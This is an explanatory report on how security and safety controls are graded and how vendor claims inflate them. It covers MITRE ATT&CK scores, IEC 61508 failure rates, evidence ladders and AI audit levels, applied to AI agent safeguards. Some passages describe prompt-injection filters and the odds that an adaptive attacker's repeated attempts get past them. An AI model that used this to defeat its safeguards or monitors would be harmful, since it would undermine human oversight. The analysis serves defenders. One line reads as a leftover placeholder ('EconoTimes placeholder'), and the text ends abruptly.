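Even a genuine score of 100% on the MITRE ATT&CK evaluations may be undesirable, because many ATT&CK techniques are also everyday administration and would set off constant alerts. *Don't Trust Vendor Claims About Getting 100% On The MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations*, from Forrester, a research firm that advises buyers, gives the example of opening a Unix shell, the command line on Linux and Mac computers. It lists three likely explanations for a claim of 100%: the vendor showed only the flattering part of the results, switched on settings that no real customer could tolerate, or treated the test as a contest.

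MITRE started to measure the problem in 2024. According to Palo Alto Networks' *MITRE ATT&CK 2024*, it added 20 harmless actions to the detection tests and 30 to the protection tests, which products were supposed to leave alone. MITRE also began to count alerts. William Booth, who ran the evaluations, said in an interview that MITRE republished that some vendors "had 100% detections, but their false-positive rate was also 90%". At that rate, a product would flag 18 of the 20 harmless actions in the detection tests. It would fail the test for "detect" in the table of action labels, because flagging nearly everything does little to distinguish attacks from harmless actions.

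A false alarm does more harm when the control blocks the action, because it stops someone's work instead of only wasting an analyst's time. Forrester adds that some malicious actions shouldn't be blocked when they occur in isolation. Packing files into an archive and sending them elsewhere, for example, may be theft or a routine backup. A vendor may therefore have a good reason to offer only an alert for some techniques, and its claim is more credible if the vendor says so than if it promises to block them all.

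### The 2025 round

MITRE (2025) published its latest enterprise results in December 2025. Eleven vendors took part, down from 19 in 2024 and about 30 in each of the two rounds before that. MITRE imitated Scattered Spider, a criminal group, and Mustang Panda, a Chinese state espionage group, in 16 steps with 90 sub-steps.

Several vendors again advertised 100%, and this time some counted sub-steps. Sophos states that it detected all 90 sub-steps, but specifies in a footnote that it did so in the run after configuration changes. Cybereason claims 90 out of 90 without any changes, and "perfect scores in detection and protection with no false positives". The false-positive claim conflicts with Forrester's *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations Return*, which reports that Cybereason, Cynet and Sophos blocked harmless activity in the protection test for false alarms. Further down its page, Cybereason changes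 "zero" false positives to "minimal" and then "extremely low".

CrowdStrike's *5 Things to Know About the MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations* also claims 100% detection, 100% protection and zero false positives, and nothing in Forrester's account contradicts it. But the protection figure covers only five tests with attacks in them. MITRE planned seven protection tests, but it dropped one because it couldn't reliably tell the attacker's changes from an administrator's, and another contained only harmless activity.

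Techzine's *Why did so many security vendors abandon MITRE's stresstest?* (2025) reports that the average detection score was almost 100% in 2025, whereas two-thirds of participants scored below 50% in 2024. It concludes that the test no longer separates good products from bad. As Techzine notes, the change in participants could explain much of the jump, because vendors choose whether to enter and those with weak products have little to gain. But prominent vendors also withdrew, including Microsoft, SentinelOne and Palo Alto Networks, which said they wanted to concentrate on their products. Clancy conceded to Infosecurity Magazine that MITRE may have made the test too hard, although scores near 100% suggest otherwise.

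High scores may also reflect preparation. MITRE announces the kind of attacker in advance, and *Decoding the 2025 MITRE ATT&CK® Evals* (Chelmo, 2026) describes a "MITRE Mode", a version of a product that is tuned for the test and never given to customers. Chelmo, who works in marketing at the security company Exabeam, also writes that in 2023 many vendors fed a leaked copy of MITRE's testing tool into their products. Chelmo gives no source for this, but even without a leak, a vendor with months to prepare for a known attacker will do better than one that meets the attacker unprepared.

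### Publishing results without a ranking

MITRE publishes all of this without naming a winner. MITRE Engenuity's *Articulate Your Capabilities with ATT&CK Evaluations* says readers "will not find scores, rankings, or ratings".

Forrester's *MITRE ATT&CK Evals* makes the best case for not ranking products, which is that buyers need different things. For example, one tested technique is searching through files and folders. A security team at a company where staff do this all day may want the product to record it silently, while a team that guards a few rarely used servers may want an alert every time. A ranking would have to treat one of these responses as better.

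ESET uses the same argument to answer the 100% claims. It reports a detection score of 66.67% and 100% protection in 2025, and says that it deliberately did not try to label every technique. It argues that analysts need a few clear alerts about severe actions, and that extra alerts about minor ones slow them down. ESET has an interest in saying this because its score was lower, but Forrester lists it among the vendors that produced only a handful of alerts per scenario, while Sophos and Trend Micro produced hundreds, so the trade-off is real. MITRE publishes the results for each sub-step, so buyers can check whether the third that ESET missed was minor.

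But few buyers do check. Forrester reports that many of the practitioners it speaks to struggle to interpret the results, and Shen and colleagues argue that MITRE's silence about what the results mean leaves vendors free to supply their own interpretation. MITRE's own messages don't help. Trifiletti's article for MITRE, *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations*, quotes a MITRE vice president comparing the evaluations to the safety certifications that builders earn, although the evaluations, unlike a certification, have no pass mark. ESET says that vendors who don't take part still lose major deals because they lack this supposed certificate.

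MITRE could fix most of this without ranking anyone if it published one standard summary per product. The summary would give the share of sub-steps that raised an alert in the first run, the number of harmless actions the product flagged or blocked, and the point at which it stopped each attack. Buyers could then weigh the figures for themselves, and they could easily see what a vendor had left out if it advertised only "100%". Chelmo similarly asks for more readable results and an official presentation on the day of release.

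There will apparently be a 2026 round, though no results seem to be out yet. Field Effect (2026), which sells a monitoring service, announced in May that it would take part. It still counted steps in that announcement, advertising its 2024 result as detections "across 100% of attack steps".

A competing test comes closer to using action labels. Poireault (2026), in *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Turn to New UK Testing Program*, reports that the British company SE Labs has started a programme called PIVOT, which follows each attack from beginning to end. SE Labs says buyers will be able to tell whether a product identified an attack, interrupted it before serious harm was possible, or detected it but let the attacker go further. CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks, Sophos, Fortinet and Broadcom have joined. SE Labs expects to publish the results in January 2027, after analysts from Forrester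 and Gartner examine the evidence.

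## Putting a number on how much of the risk is removed

An action label such as "block" doesn't show how often the control succeeds. Safety engineers show this by tying their grades to numbers. The most widely used standard for this is IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems in places such as chemical plants. It defines four safety integrity levels (SILs), each representing a range of failure probabilities.

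In a tank where the pressure may rise too high, a sensor measures the pressure, a small computer reads the sensor, and a valve shuts off the inflow if the pressure passes a limit. Engineers call this chain a safety function. It rarely has to act, so they grade it by the chance that it will fail when it does. If it has to act more than once a year, they grade it by its rate of dangerous failures per hour instead. The grade bands come from the 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations* (2024) and from PR electronics, which makes parts for such systems.

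| Level | Chance of failing when needed | Risk reduction factor | Dangerous failures per hour, if needed often |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10 to 100 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 100 to 1,000 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 to 10,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 to 100,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

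The risk reduction factor is one divided by the chance of failure. A function that fails one time in 500 makes the accident 500 times rarer. The hypothetical email filter from earlier let 550 of 1,000 attacks reach the assistant, so its factor is about 1.8, below the minimum of ten for the lowest grade. A high enough factor doesn't qualify a product for a SIL by itself, because the standard also has rules about backup components and about how the maker designs and checks the product.

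Most of the calculation concerns hidden faults. A valve that jams unnoticed stays jammed until the next test, which is six months away on average if tests are yearly. The chance that the valve is jammed at any given moment is therefore roughly its failure rate multiplied by half the time between tests. In the 61508 Association's worked example, a valve develops 2.1 hidden dangerous faults per million hours. Half a year is 4,380 hours, so the chance is about 0.0092, or one in 109.

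The whole safety function in that example has three sensors, duplicated electronics and two valves. Its risk reduction factor is initially calculated as 777. A larger allowance for faults that affect several sensors at once reduces it to 717, and an allowance for imperfect tests reduces it to 295. Opening and closing a valve once a year doesn't reveal whether it leaks when shut, and leaks account for 15% of the valve failures in the example. All three results are SIL 2, so a buyer who sees only the grade can't tell whether the factor is 777 or 295.

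Diagnostic coverage, a narrower measure, is the share of a device's dangerous faults that its own automatic checks find. Under ISO 13849-1, a related standard for machinery, coverage is "low" from 60%, "medium" from 90% and "high" from 99%, and IEC 61508 uses the same thresholds. Schulze and Aschenbrenner (2024), who work for the certification company exida, assessed a device that drives solenoid valves and alarms. They predicted 106 detected and 56 undetected dangerous failures per billion hours, so its coverage is 106 out of 162, or 65%, which is "low". Unlike "partially mitigated", "low" has a fixed meaning here, so anyone with the two failure rates can check it.

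The term would be easy to misread on a security product. An email filter might detect 99% of its own breakdowns, such as a crash that lets all email through unscanned, and still miss half of all attacks while working normally.

### When a barrier earns credit

Plants usually have several barriers against the same accident, and layer of protection analysis calculates their combined effect. The analyst estimates how often the initial fault occurs, multiplies this by each barrier's chance of failing, and compares the result with the frequency the company is willing to accept. Suppose a tank begins to overfill once every ten years, the operator fails to respond to the alarm one time in ten, and the automatic shutdown fails one time in 100. The tank then overflows about once in 10,000 years.

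Multiplying like this is valid only if each barrier meets certain conditions. Instrumentation Tools' *Protection Layers* lists four:

- **Specific:** its designers built it for this particular risk.
- **Independent:** it still works when another barrier has failed, and the event that started the trouble doesn't disable it.
- **Dependable:** it works often enough, and predictably enough, to justify the number the analyst gives it.
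- **Auditable:** someone can inspect or test it to confirm that number.

If the alarm and the shutdown both read the same level sensor, only one gets credit, and the estimate worsens to once in 1,000 years at best. Primatech, a consultancy, warns that mistakes like crediting both are common and that the same safeguard may qualify against one accident but not another. Auditability gets the least attention, and *Auditing IPLs Using Safety Critical Functions Manuals* (2014) says people often ignore it until someone has to do the audit.

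Under these rules, the email filter would get credit against malicious instructions in the body of an email but not against those in attachments. A software check that stops the assistant from sending files to outsiders would get separate credit, because it works even if the filter misses the email. A policy telling staff to "use AI responsibly" would get no credit.

### Three calculations

Suppose a detector catches 90% of attacks, and the security team acts on half of its alerts in time. Of every 100 attacks, 90 raise an alert and the team stops 45. The vendor can truthfully advertise a 90% detection rate even though only 45% of attacks are stopped. The calculation also shows where to spend money. A better detector that catches 99% of attacks would raise the share stopped only to 49.5%, whereas a team that acted in time on 90% of the original detector's alerts would raise it to 81%.

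Two barriers each fail one time in ten. If they fail independently, both fail one time in 100. But if a tenth of each barrier's failures come from a cause that disables both, such as a power cut, the chance of a shared failure is 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.01. Each barrier also has a 0.09 chance of failing for its own reasons, so the chance that both do is 0.09 × 0.09, or 0.0081. The total chance that both fail is then 0.0181, about one in 55.

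Adding a third barrier of the same kind would improve the result only slightly, to about one in 93, whereas three independent barriers would give one in 1,000. The company can't do better than one in 100 however many more it buys, because the shared cause disables them all.

Engineers call the shared fraction the beta factor, and there is evidence that they have set it too low. Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015), in *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations. They suggest beta factors of 11% to 20%, depending on the equipment, whereas the industry's handbook had used 5% to 7%. At 20%, the two barriers above would fail together about one time in 38. The installations differed a lot, and some had no shared failures for certain types of equipment, so these averages may be wrong for any particular site.

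If a filter blocks 95% of attempts, the chance that it blocks 50 independent attempts in a row is 0.95^50, or about 8%, so an attacker who tries 50 times has about a 92% chance of getting at least one through. The attacker's chance passes 50% on the fourteenth attempt. Even a filter that blocks 99% of attempts would let at least one of the 50 through with a probability of about 39%. Limiting the number of attempts may reduce this risk more than improving the filter. Cutting off each sender after five attempts lowers the chance that the 95% filter lets one through to about 23%.

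The 92% figure depends on the attempts being independent. Someone who sends the identical email 50 times may fail every time, while someone who learns from each failure will probably have a better than 92% chance of succeeding at least once.

### Certified failure rates and field data

All these calculations depend on their inputs. Makers of safety equipment often pay a certifier, such as exida or one of the German TÜV companies, to assess how often a device will fail, and plants use the figure on the certificate. Dearden, a safety consultant, compared typical certificate values with values from field databases. In the table, a transmitter is a sensor that sends its readings to a control system, and a solenoid valve is a small valve operated by an electric current.

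| Device | Years between dangerous failures, on certificates | Years between dangerous failures, in the field | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature transmitter | 2,900 | 150 | 19 |
| Pressure transmitter | 1,000 | 150 | 6.7 |
| Flow transmitter | 900 | 225 | 4 |
| Remotely operated valve | 200 | 115 | 1.7 |
| Solenoid valve | 200 | 125 | 1.6 |
| Level transmitter | 140 | 115 | 1.2 |

These are rounded, typical values, not the results of a formal study. Dearden attributes the gap to what happens to equipment after installation. The certifier's analysis assumes reference conditions, but people stand on the equipment, water drips on it, scaffolding hits it and lightning strikes nearby.

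Individual certificates can be wrong by much more. Goble's *Assumed 10 Demands Per Year* describes two certificates for the same solenoid valve, one implying a dangerous failure about every 600 years and the other about every 250,000 years. The second certificate assumes ten demands a year. Goble's best guess is that the certifier cycled the valve rapidly until it wore out, then calculated the failure rate as if those cycles had been spread over many years. *Getting Realistic Failure Rate Data Part 5*, from exida, works backwards from a similar certificate and concludes that its certifier did this. But a valve in a chemical plant may sit still for years, which makes it more likely to stick than to wear out.

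The gap is smaller but still large for actuators, the devices that move valves. exida's *Getting Realistic Failure Rate Data Part 6* cites plant data from the chemical company Dow with 21 dangerous failures per 100 million hours. It compares this rate with certificate figures of 4 and 0.8.

Goble works for exida, which issued the less favorable solenoid certificate and competes with the other certifier, so these cases are not a random sample. But the complaint also comes from outside exida. Summers, Goble and colleagues (2023), in *Using Credible Failure Rates for SIS Ensures Process Safety*, announced a panel that included engineers from Bayer and Praxair. Its premise was that many published and certified failure rates are too low, so plants reach their SILs on paper but probably not in practice.

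exida's own predictions have weaker support than it suggests. Bukowski, Goble and Harris (2021), in *Comparison of Valve Failure Rates Estimated from Field Failure Data*, compared them with records for three types of valve, and every prediction fell within the range that the records allowed. However, no group of valves had more than one failure, so the ranges were very wide. For one type, the 70% confidence interval ran from 115 to 2,378 failures per billion hours, and a prediction would have had to be very bad to fall outside it.

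Makers can also improve a grade by changing what they count. The safe failure fraction is the share of a device's failures that are harmless or detected by the device itself. Summers explains that the IEC 61508 committee introduced it to stop manufacturers from claiming high SILs for single devices based on optimistic failure rates, but makers calculate it from the same doubtful data. Risknowlogy's *SIL 3 Mechanical Devices, Really?* describes a valve with 436 harmless and 244 undetected dangerous failures per billion hours. Its safe failure fraction is 64%, and a simple device like this needs over 90% to claim SIL 3 without a backup. If the maker counted another 1,800 harmless failures, the valve would qualify without being any safer.

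Some field data are closer to the makers' figures. Dupont, Litz and Netter, in *Sources of Mistakes in PFD Calculations for Safety-Related Loop Typicals*, calculated how often typical safety functions in chemical plants should fail and compared the results with records from up to 37 companies. For a function that guards against high pressure, the makers' laboratory rates gave one failure in about 480 demands. Rates from field databases, mostly from offshore platforms, gave one in 11. The companies' records for 2005 suggested between one in 210 and one in 370. The laboratory figure was somewhat optimistic, but the database figure was far too pessimistic for a plant on land. For the temperature and level functions, the plants did better than even the laboratory rates predicted. However, the companies reported their own failures, and the calculation assumes that their tests found every hidden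 fault, so the true results were probably a little worse.

A reader should therefore ask where any "field" figure comes from. *Operational data-driven prediction for failure rates of equipment in safety instrumented systems* (2019) found that similar equipment failed at different rates even among six Norwegian oil and gas facilities. *Uncertainties in Equipment Reliability Data* (2015) reports a case where vendor and site figures for shutdown valves were fairly close, but says site data elsewhere have varied by up to a factor of 100.

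### The certifiers' reply

The certifiers' main defence concerns which failures should count. IEC 61508 distinguishes random failures, such as a part failing with age, from systematic ones, which have a specific cause that can be removed, such as a design error or a bad installation. Only random failures go into the calculation. According to exida, a TÜV engineer argued that most failures of mechanical devices are systematic and therefore don't count. This is a rival's account, but two engineers at companies that buy the equipment defend much the same position.

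Schmitt-Pauksztat and Hablawetz (2022), in *Random Failures of Mechanical Components in Safety Instrumented Systems*, used three years of failure reports from chemical plants. Counting all failures gave a rate of about 1,000 failures per billion hours. Counting only random failures that were both dangerous and hidden gave fewer than 100. When they also excluded wear and looked only at the valve and its actuator, the rate was below 25. Part of this fortyfold drop is uncontroversial, since a valve that closes when it shouldn't is a nuisance rather than a danger. The rest comes from classing causes such as corrosion and faulty installation as systematic rather than random. They argue that plants should fix these causes, because no calculation can compensate for them.

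That is good advice for a plant's engineers, but it doesn't justify leaving such failures out of a figure that buyers will read as the chance that the valve works. Thomas, in *IEC 61511 is Wrong About Systematic Failures*, points out that many systematic failures happen at unpredictable times. A device with poor frost protection, for instance, doesn't fail on a known date. Thomas sits on the committees for IEC 61508 and for IEC 61511, its counterpart for the process industries, and estimates that certified failure rates are frequently ten times lower than rates from field data. *On the Importance of Using Realistic Data for Safety System Calculations* (2021) notes that IEC 61511 itself requires failure rates based on field feedback from similar devices in similar conditions.

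The certifiers have a better case when they say the standard fits mechanical parts badly. In *Is the mode of operation a meaningful measure for mechanical components*, Schumacher and Isenberg give the example of a flood barrier that a town needs two to five times a year. The standard's rules for frequent use would require roughly one test a day, which would wear out the barrier, since its drive may be built for only 1,000 to 2,500 movements. Schumacher works for TÜV Rheinland, and the article describes a project to give certifiers a common method. CEN's *EN 17955:2024*, a European standard for evaluating safety valves and actuators, now provides one. It should at least make it harder for two certifiers' figures for the same valve to differ by a factor of 400.

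### Whether the method suits AI safeguards

A pressure valve's failure rate is useful because the valve stays the same and next year's conditions will probably resemble last year's. Neither is true of an AI safeguard, since its developer may update it every few weeks and attackers look for whatever it misses. Published AI defences have done far worse against attackers who adapt to them than in their original tests.

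An AI filter's misses are also mostly systematic in the sense of IEC 61508, because they come from flaws in its training or design that every copy shares. A strict reading of the standard would exclude them from the failure calculation, as it would exclude a corroded valve. Thomas's answer, applied to filters, is that a customer who can't predict which attacks will get through still needs to know how many will.

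Shared weaknesses are a bigger problem for language-model filters than for the barriers in a chemical plant. If a company runs two filters built on the same model, a message that fools one may well fool the other. An attacker will also search for a message that defeats both, whereas a power cut isn't aimed at a plant's barriers. The beta factor could be close to 100%, in which case the second filter would add almost nothing.

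The required failure rates may also be far too low for a test to demonstrate. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) observes that an image classifier that fails once in 100 million images is still unusable in a car whose acceptable rate is once in a billion. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020) compares similar targets across industries and argues for testing AI on inputs unlike those it was trained on. A test set can't contain every such input, so a low failure rate in testing doesn't guarantee a low one in use. Dearden found the same weakness in certificates that assume reference conditions.

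AI safeguards should still have numbers, because a measured block rate can set an upper limit on the protection, which the word "robust" doesn't. An adaptive attacker can reuse the attacks from the vendor's test. If 5% of those attacks got through, an attacker who knows them should do at least that well against the same version of the filter. The 95% block rate is then an upper limit on the protection against such an attacker, and the third calculation shows what that limit means over 50 attempts.

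Numbers also make a bad claim easier to catch. Both solenoid certificates gave a failure rate, so Goble could compare them and spot the discrepancy, which would have been impossible if both had only said "highly reliable". One certificate also stated its assumption about demands, which allowed Goble to explain the discrepancy.

The main danger is that people will copy the number without its assumptions. exida's *Too Good to Be True* criticizes designers who "blindly follow certificates", including a certificate that implied a single dangerous actuator failure in over 37,000 years. People could likewise repeat a block rate without its conditions unless both are stated in the same sentence.

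The email filter's 60% quarantine rate, for example, needs a 95% confidence interval (57% to 63%) and a warning to expect a lower rate against attackers who adapt, since those in the test could not. The interval reflects only chance variation in which emails were tested. A larger test would narrow it but wouldn't show how well the filter works against attackers who adapt, so the vendor would do better to spend the money on a second test in which attackers can see the filter's responses and try again.

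## Grading the evidence behind the claim

Suppose two vendors each claim that their email filter quarantines 60% of malicious emails. One ran the test itself and published only the percentage. The other gave its filter to an outside laboratory, which published the test emails and the results. The filters may work equally well, but a buyer has much better reason to believe the second vendor's figure.

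The strength of a control and the evidence for it need separate grades. If one grade covered both, "medium" could mean either a strong filter that nobody has tested or a mediocre one that a laboratory has tested thoroughly, and buyers wouldn't know whether to ask for more tests or a better filter.

### What a Common Criteria level means

Common Criteria (2022), an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products, has seven evaluation assurance levels (EALs), which describe how thoroughly evaluators examined a product. In the table, "formal" means written in mathematical notation, which allows proofs, and "semi-formal" means written in a restricted language with fixed meanings.

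| Level | Name | What the evaluation adds | Attack potential the product must resist |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAL1 | Functionally tested | Independent tests against the documentation; a search for publicly known weaknesses | None specified |
| EAL2 | Structurally tested | A basic description of the architecture; the developer's own test results, which evaluators check selectively | Basic |
| EAL3 | Methodically tested and checked | Fuller test coverage; controls on the developer's working environment | Basic |
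| EAL4 | Methodically designed, tested and reviewed | A complete interface specification; part of the implementation, such as source code | Enhanced-basic |
| EAL5 | Semi-formally designed and tested | Semi-formal descriptions of the design | Moderate |
| EAL6 | Semi-formally verified design and tested | A formal model of selected security policies | High |
| EAL7 | Formally verified design and tested | A formal presentation of the high-level design; confirmation of all the developer's test results | High |

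Evaluators apply these levels to the security functions that the vendor lists in a document called the security target. The vendor of an email filter could list only the functions that control who may change the filter's settings. The filter could then reach EAL4 even if it missed every malicious email, because nobody would have evaluated whether it catches them. A buyer should therefore read the security target before looking at the level.

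The levels do partly reflect how strong an attack the product withstood, as the last column shows. At EAL6, evaluators tried to break the listed functions with the skill and resources of a very capable attacker, and failed. At EAL7, the simulated attacker is no stronger, but formal analysis and more complete testing add confidence in the result.

Higher assurance levels under Common Criteria cost more to reach. Evaluators can assess a product at EAL1 without any help from its developer. EAL4 is the highest level a vendor is likely to be able to afford for an existing product line, and EAL7 is practical only for products with a narrow security function. A vendor can add requirements to a level but cannot claim the level with a requirement removed, so "EAL4, except for the source code" is not a valid claim. AI vendors could usefully adopt this rule, since a "partially" label often means a full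 claim with an unnamed part missing.

### Evidence that is hard to forge

A grade for evidence can also describe how hard the evidence would be to fake. SLSA, a set of levels for the security of the software supply chain, does this for provenance, which is a record of who built a software package, from what source and by what process. SLSA's *Build* describes four levels:

- **L0:** there are no requirements.
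- **L1:** the record exists, but anyone can easily forge it.
- **L2:** a hosted build service creates and signs the record. Forging it takes a deliberate attack, though perhaps an easy one.
- **L3:** the service also keeps its signing keys away from the people whose software it builds, and stops one build from influencing another. Forging the record is then beyond most attackers.

A package full of security holes can reach SLSA L3, because the level concerns only where the package came from. A claim of "SLSA 3" should also name the version and track, because the levels have changed. The first version of SLSA had a single scale from 1 to 4, version 1.0 dropped the part about source code, and version 1.2 brought it back as a separate track. SLSA also reorganised that track's levels while version 1.2 was still in draft.

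The same idea applies to test results. A vendor that runs its own test on its own computers can change the numbers afterwards without readers being able to tell. If a hosted service ran the test and signed the results, the vendor would have to attack the service to change them. This would rule out the simplest kind of cheating with little extra effort, though it wouldn't make the test harder or the emails more realistic.

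### Rating a safeguard and its evidence separately

*AgentStripes* (Naik, Poudel and colleagues, 2026) places one released version of an AI agent on a scale from 0 to 7 "stripes". It assesses 12 areas containing 40 capabilities, including that "a run cannot continue without limit in steps, time or spend". Each capability gets a rating of 0 (absent), 1 (basic), 2 (adequate) or 3 (strong), and the evidence for that rating gets a separate grade.

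| Evidence grade | Where the evidence comes from | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| E0 | Nobody could assess the capability | 0 |
| E1 | Documentation | 0.50 |
| E2 | Code or configuration | 0.70 |
| E3 | The developer's own runs, after an integrity check | 0.85 |
| E4 | A published set of tests that anyone can run again | 0.95 |
| E5a | Runs in the assessor's own isolated environment | 1.00 |
| E5b | Testing by a party independent of both developer and assessor | 1.00 |

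The first vendor's 60% is only E1 on this ladder. It comes from a test, but the vendor has published nothing that would let an outsider check it, so it counts as a statement in the vendor's documentation.

The overall score is an average of the ratings, each divided by three and multiplied by its evidence credit, with more serious capabilities weighted more heavily. It runs from 0 to 100, with one stripe for every 12.5 points. Because the score combines the two grades, a strong safeguard that may not exist can score higher than an adequate one that does. For example, a strong approval step that appears only in the documentation scores 3/3 × 0.50, or 0.50, while an adequate one that an assessor has found in the code scores 2/3 × 0.70, or 0.47. Naik and colleagues acknowledge that documentation can score as high as code in this way, and they publish the ratings and evidence grades alongside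 the score.

Gates do more than the score to keep weak evidence from earning a high level. A gate is a requirement that caps the level however high the score is, and there are three:

1. The basics gate holds an agent at 0 stripes if nobody can tell what the agent is for, how to run it or what its tools do, or if its published code contains passwords or keys.
2. The safety gate holds it at 1 stripe if any of six safeguards is less than adequate. These include limits on how long a run can last, approval or other constraints for consequential actions, and isolation of any code that the agent writes and runs.
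3. The demonstration gate holds it at 2 stripes until someone has shown the safety behaviours in actual runs. The developer's runs allow up to 4 stripes, and a rerunnable test suite or the assessor's own tests allow up to 6. Only independent testing allows 7.

The third gate has detailed conditions. For example, to show that an agent resists instructions hidden in outside content, a tester must run at least 20 attacks that the developer hasn't seen, at least five times each, without any triggering a consequential action. Most vendors publish much less than this, but 20 attacks is still few. An agent that obeyed 14% of such attacks, the same ones every time, would have about a 5% chance of passing.

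The first two gates are weaker because they check only the rating. If an agent's documentation described 40 strong safeguards that didn't exist, and the assessors believed it, every capability would earn 0.50. The total score of 50 would earn four stripes, which the third gate would reduce to two, the level named "Safeguarded as built". The next version of the method closes most of this gap by requiring evidence from code, or something stronger, for nearly every capability in the gates.

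### The trial on 30 agents

Naik and colleagues tried the method on 30 public agent projects written in Python. Three language-model judges, all versions of Anthropic's Claude, rated each project from its code and documentation. The third gate capped every project at two stripes because nobody ran the agents, so the lack of higher ratings is not a criticism of the agents.

Below the cap, 17 projects got one stripe and one got two. The other 12 were undecided, nine between zero and one stripe and three between one and two. The judges could not rate some capabilities that the gates depend on. In every such case, the material they needed was in the project but not in the selection they saw, which was limited to 90,000 characters. They typically saw 11 files, from agents whose folders typically held more than 130.

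The safety gate was the binding limit for 20 projects, mostly because the agent ran generated code without isolating it or could take consequential actions without approval. Six of the seven toolkits for building agents failed the gate, three of them only because a safeguard they provide is switched off by default.

The repeat judgements are the most useful part of the trial. When a second panel judged the same material, 27 of the 30 levels matched. In another comparison, the selection of files changed for most projects, and only 11 of 22 levels matched, which is no better than chance. The panels still agreed on most individual ratings. The levels differed because some capabilities could be rated by only one panel, and a single unrated safeguard can change the whole level.

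Human assessors also work from samples, so an assessment report should list what the assessor examined. Another assessor who reads different files may reach a different level without either making a mistake. The 27 out of 30 figure is also less reassuring than it looks, because all the judges came from one family of models and probably share blind spots. Software confirmed that 99% of the first panel's quotations appear in the files, but nobody has checked whether the quotations support the ratings.

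The levels also depend heavily on the threshold for the safety gate. Relaxing it from "adequate" to "basic" would change the levels of 13 of the 30 projects. By contrast, in 2,000 random variations of the credits, weights and other scoring settings, the final level changed for at most one project. The authors chose the threshold themselves, without outside experts, and revised the rules after seeing early results. Under the earlier rules, 26 projects had one stripe and four had two, with none undecided in the headline figures.

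Naik and colleagues call the model uncalibrated and its levels unvalidated, and write that claiming more stripes mean fewer failures "would be unsupported" until they do a further study. They advise against using a level to accept an agent for deployment, certify it, show compliance, rank agents publicly or predict incidents. The remaining users are developers who want to improve an agent, reviewers who want a first look at its safeguards, and researchers. The evidence ladder, but not the stripes, is worth borrowing now for coverage claims.

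### How much an auditor takes on trust

The strength of outside evidence depends on how much access the evaluators had. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of companies that build the most capable AI systems. At the lowest level, auditors mostly accept what the company tells them, while at the highest they assume that it may be trying to deceive them.

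| Level | Time and access | Can detect | Cannot detect | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; use of several versions of a model through an interface, with safety filters on or off; some internal information | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; basic failures of safeguards | Abilities that need skilled prompting to bring out; gaps between documents and practice; intentional concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
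| AAL-2, moderate | Months; removal of all safeguards; samples of training logs; interviews with staff | Negligence; cherry-picked test results; gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined | Problems in areas not sampled; long-running concealment; secret training runs | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to models, and authority to examine any process or decision | Most concealment; undisclosed major training runs | Sabotaged monitoring; collusion between several parties; compromised hardware | Several million dollars a year |
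| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and surprise inspections by several teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new ways to evade checks; unknown flaws in established cryptography | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues describe the cost estimates as very uncertain. They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for advanced AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

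In January 2026, the paper described AAL-1 as achievable immediately and expected AAL-2 to become feasible by the middle of the year, if companies and auditors first agreed on methods and on ways to protect trade secrets. AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only with large investments that would have to begin soon. The last two dates were little more than guesses, since the paper also calls AAL-4 infeasible at the time of writing. Many of its authors work for organisations that assess AI models, such as METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, and so have an interest in more audits, but their list of what AAL-1 misses is long and specific.

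An AAL, like an EAL, can go with any verdict. An AAL-2 audit might conclude that a company's safeguards are poor, and that conclusion would be more believable than an AAL-1 audit's conclusion that nothing was wrong. The paper's sample conclusion for AAL-1 is that, in three weeks of testing, the auditors found no evidence that a system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. A company could easily shorten this to "independently audited for cyber risk", which would omit how long the auditors tested the system and what access they had. Readers need those details most to interpret "no evidence".

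An independent assessment can still depend on the company's word. At AAL-1, auditors may rely on the company's written statements about how it trained the model and how it makes decisions. If a statement is false, the auditor repeats the error, and readers trust the auditor more than the company. Brundage and colleagues note that such work would not qualify as an audit under some other industries' standards, but they rate it above self-assessment alone.

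The paper places some assessments from shortly before its publication at AAL-1. Where an audit report doesn't state a level, a reader can estimate it by checking three things:

- whether the auditors spent weeks or months
- whether they could remove the safeguards
- whether they confirmed the company's statements or only collected them

Audits won't always fit a single level, because each level combines time, access and scope. A team might get deep access to one system for three weeks, which meets AAL-2's condition on access but not on time. The safest label is the lowest level the audit reaches on any of the three, with a note about what went beyond it.

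### Where machine-checked proof fits

A test shows what happened on the inputs someone tried, while a proof can cover every possible input within stated limits. In a machine-checked proof, a computer has verified each step. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) explains that proofs about software were too expensive for almost everyone until recently.

According to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries in a project with the company Theorem, and found bugs that had gone undetected for years.

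The short version of this result would be that the libraries "cannot crash". EconoTimes placeholder

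## One toolkit rated on several scales

Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit is free, open-source software that checks an AI agent's actions before they happen. When an agent tries to query a database or send an email, the toolkit checks the attempt against rules the customer has chosen, then allows it, refuses it or asks a person to approve it. It also includes identity checks, logs and many scanners. Microsoft has rated the toolkit against published lists of threats at least six times, with results ranging from ten out of ten risks covered to none fully covered.

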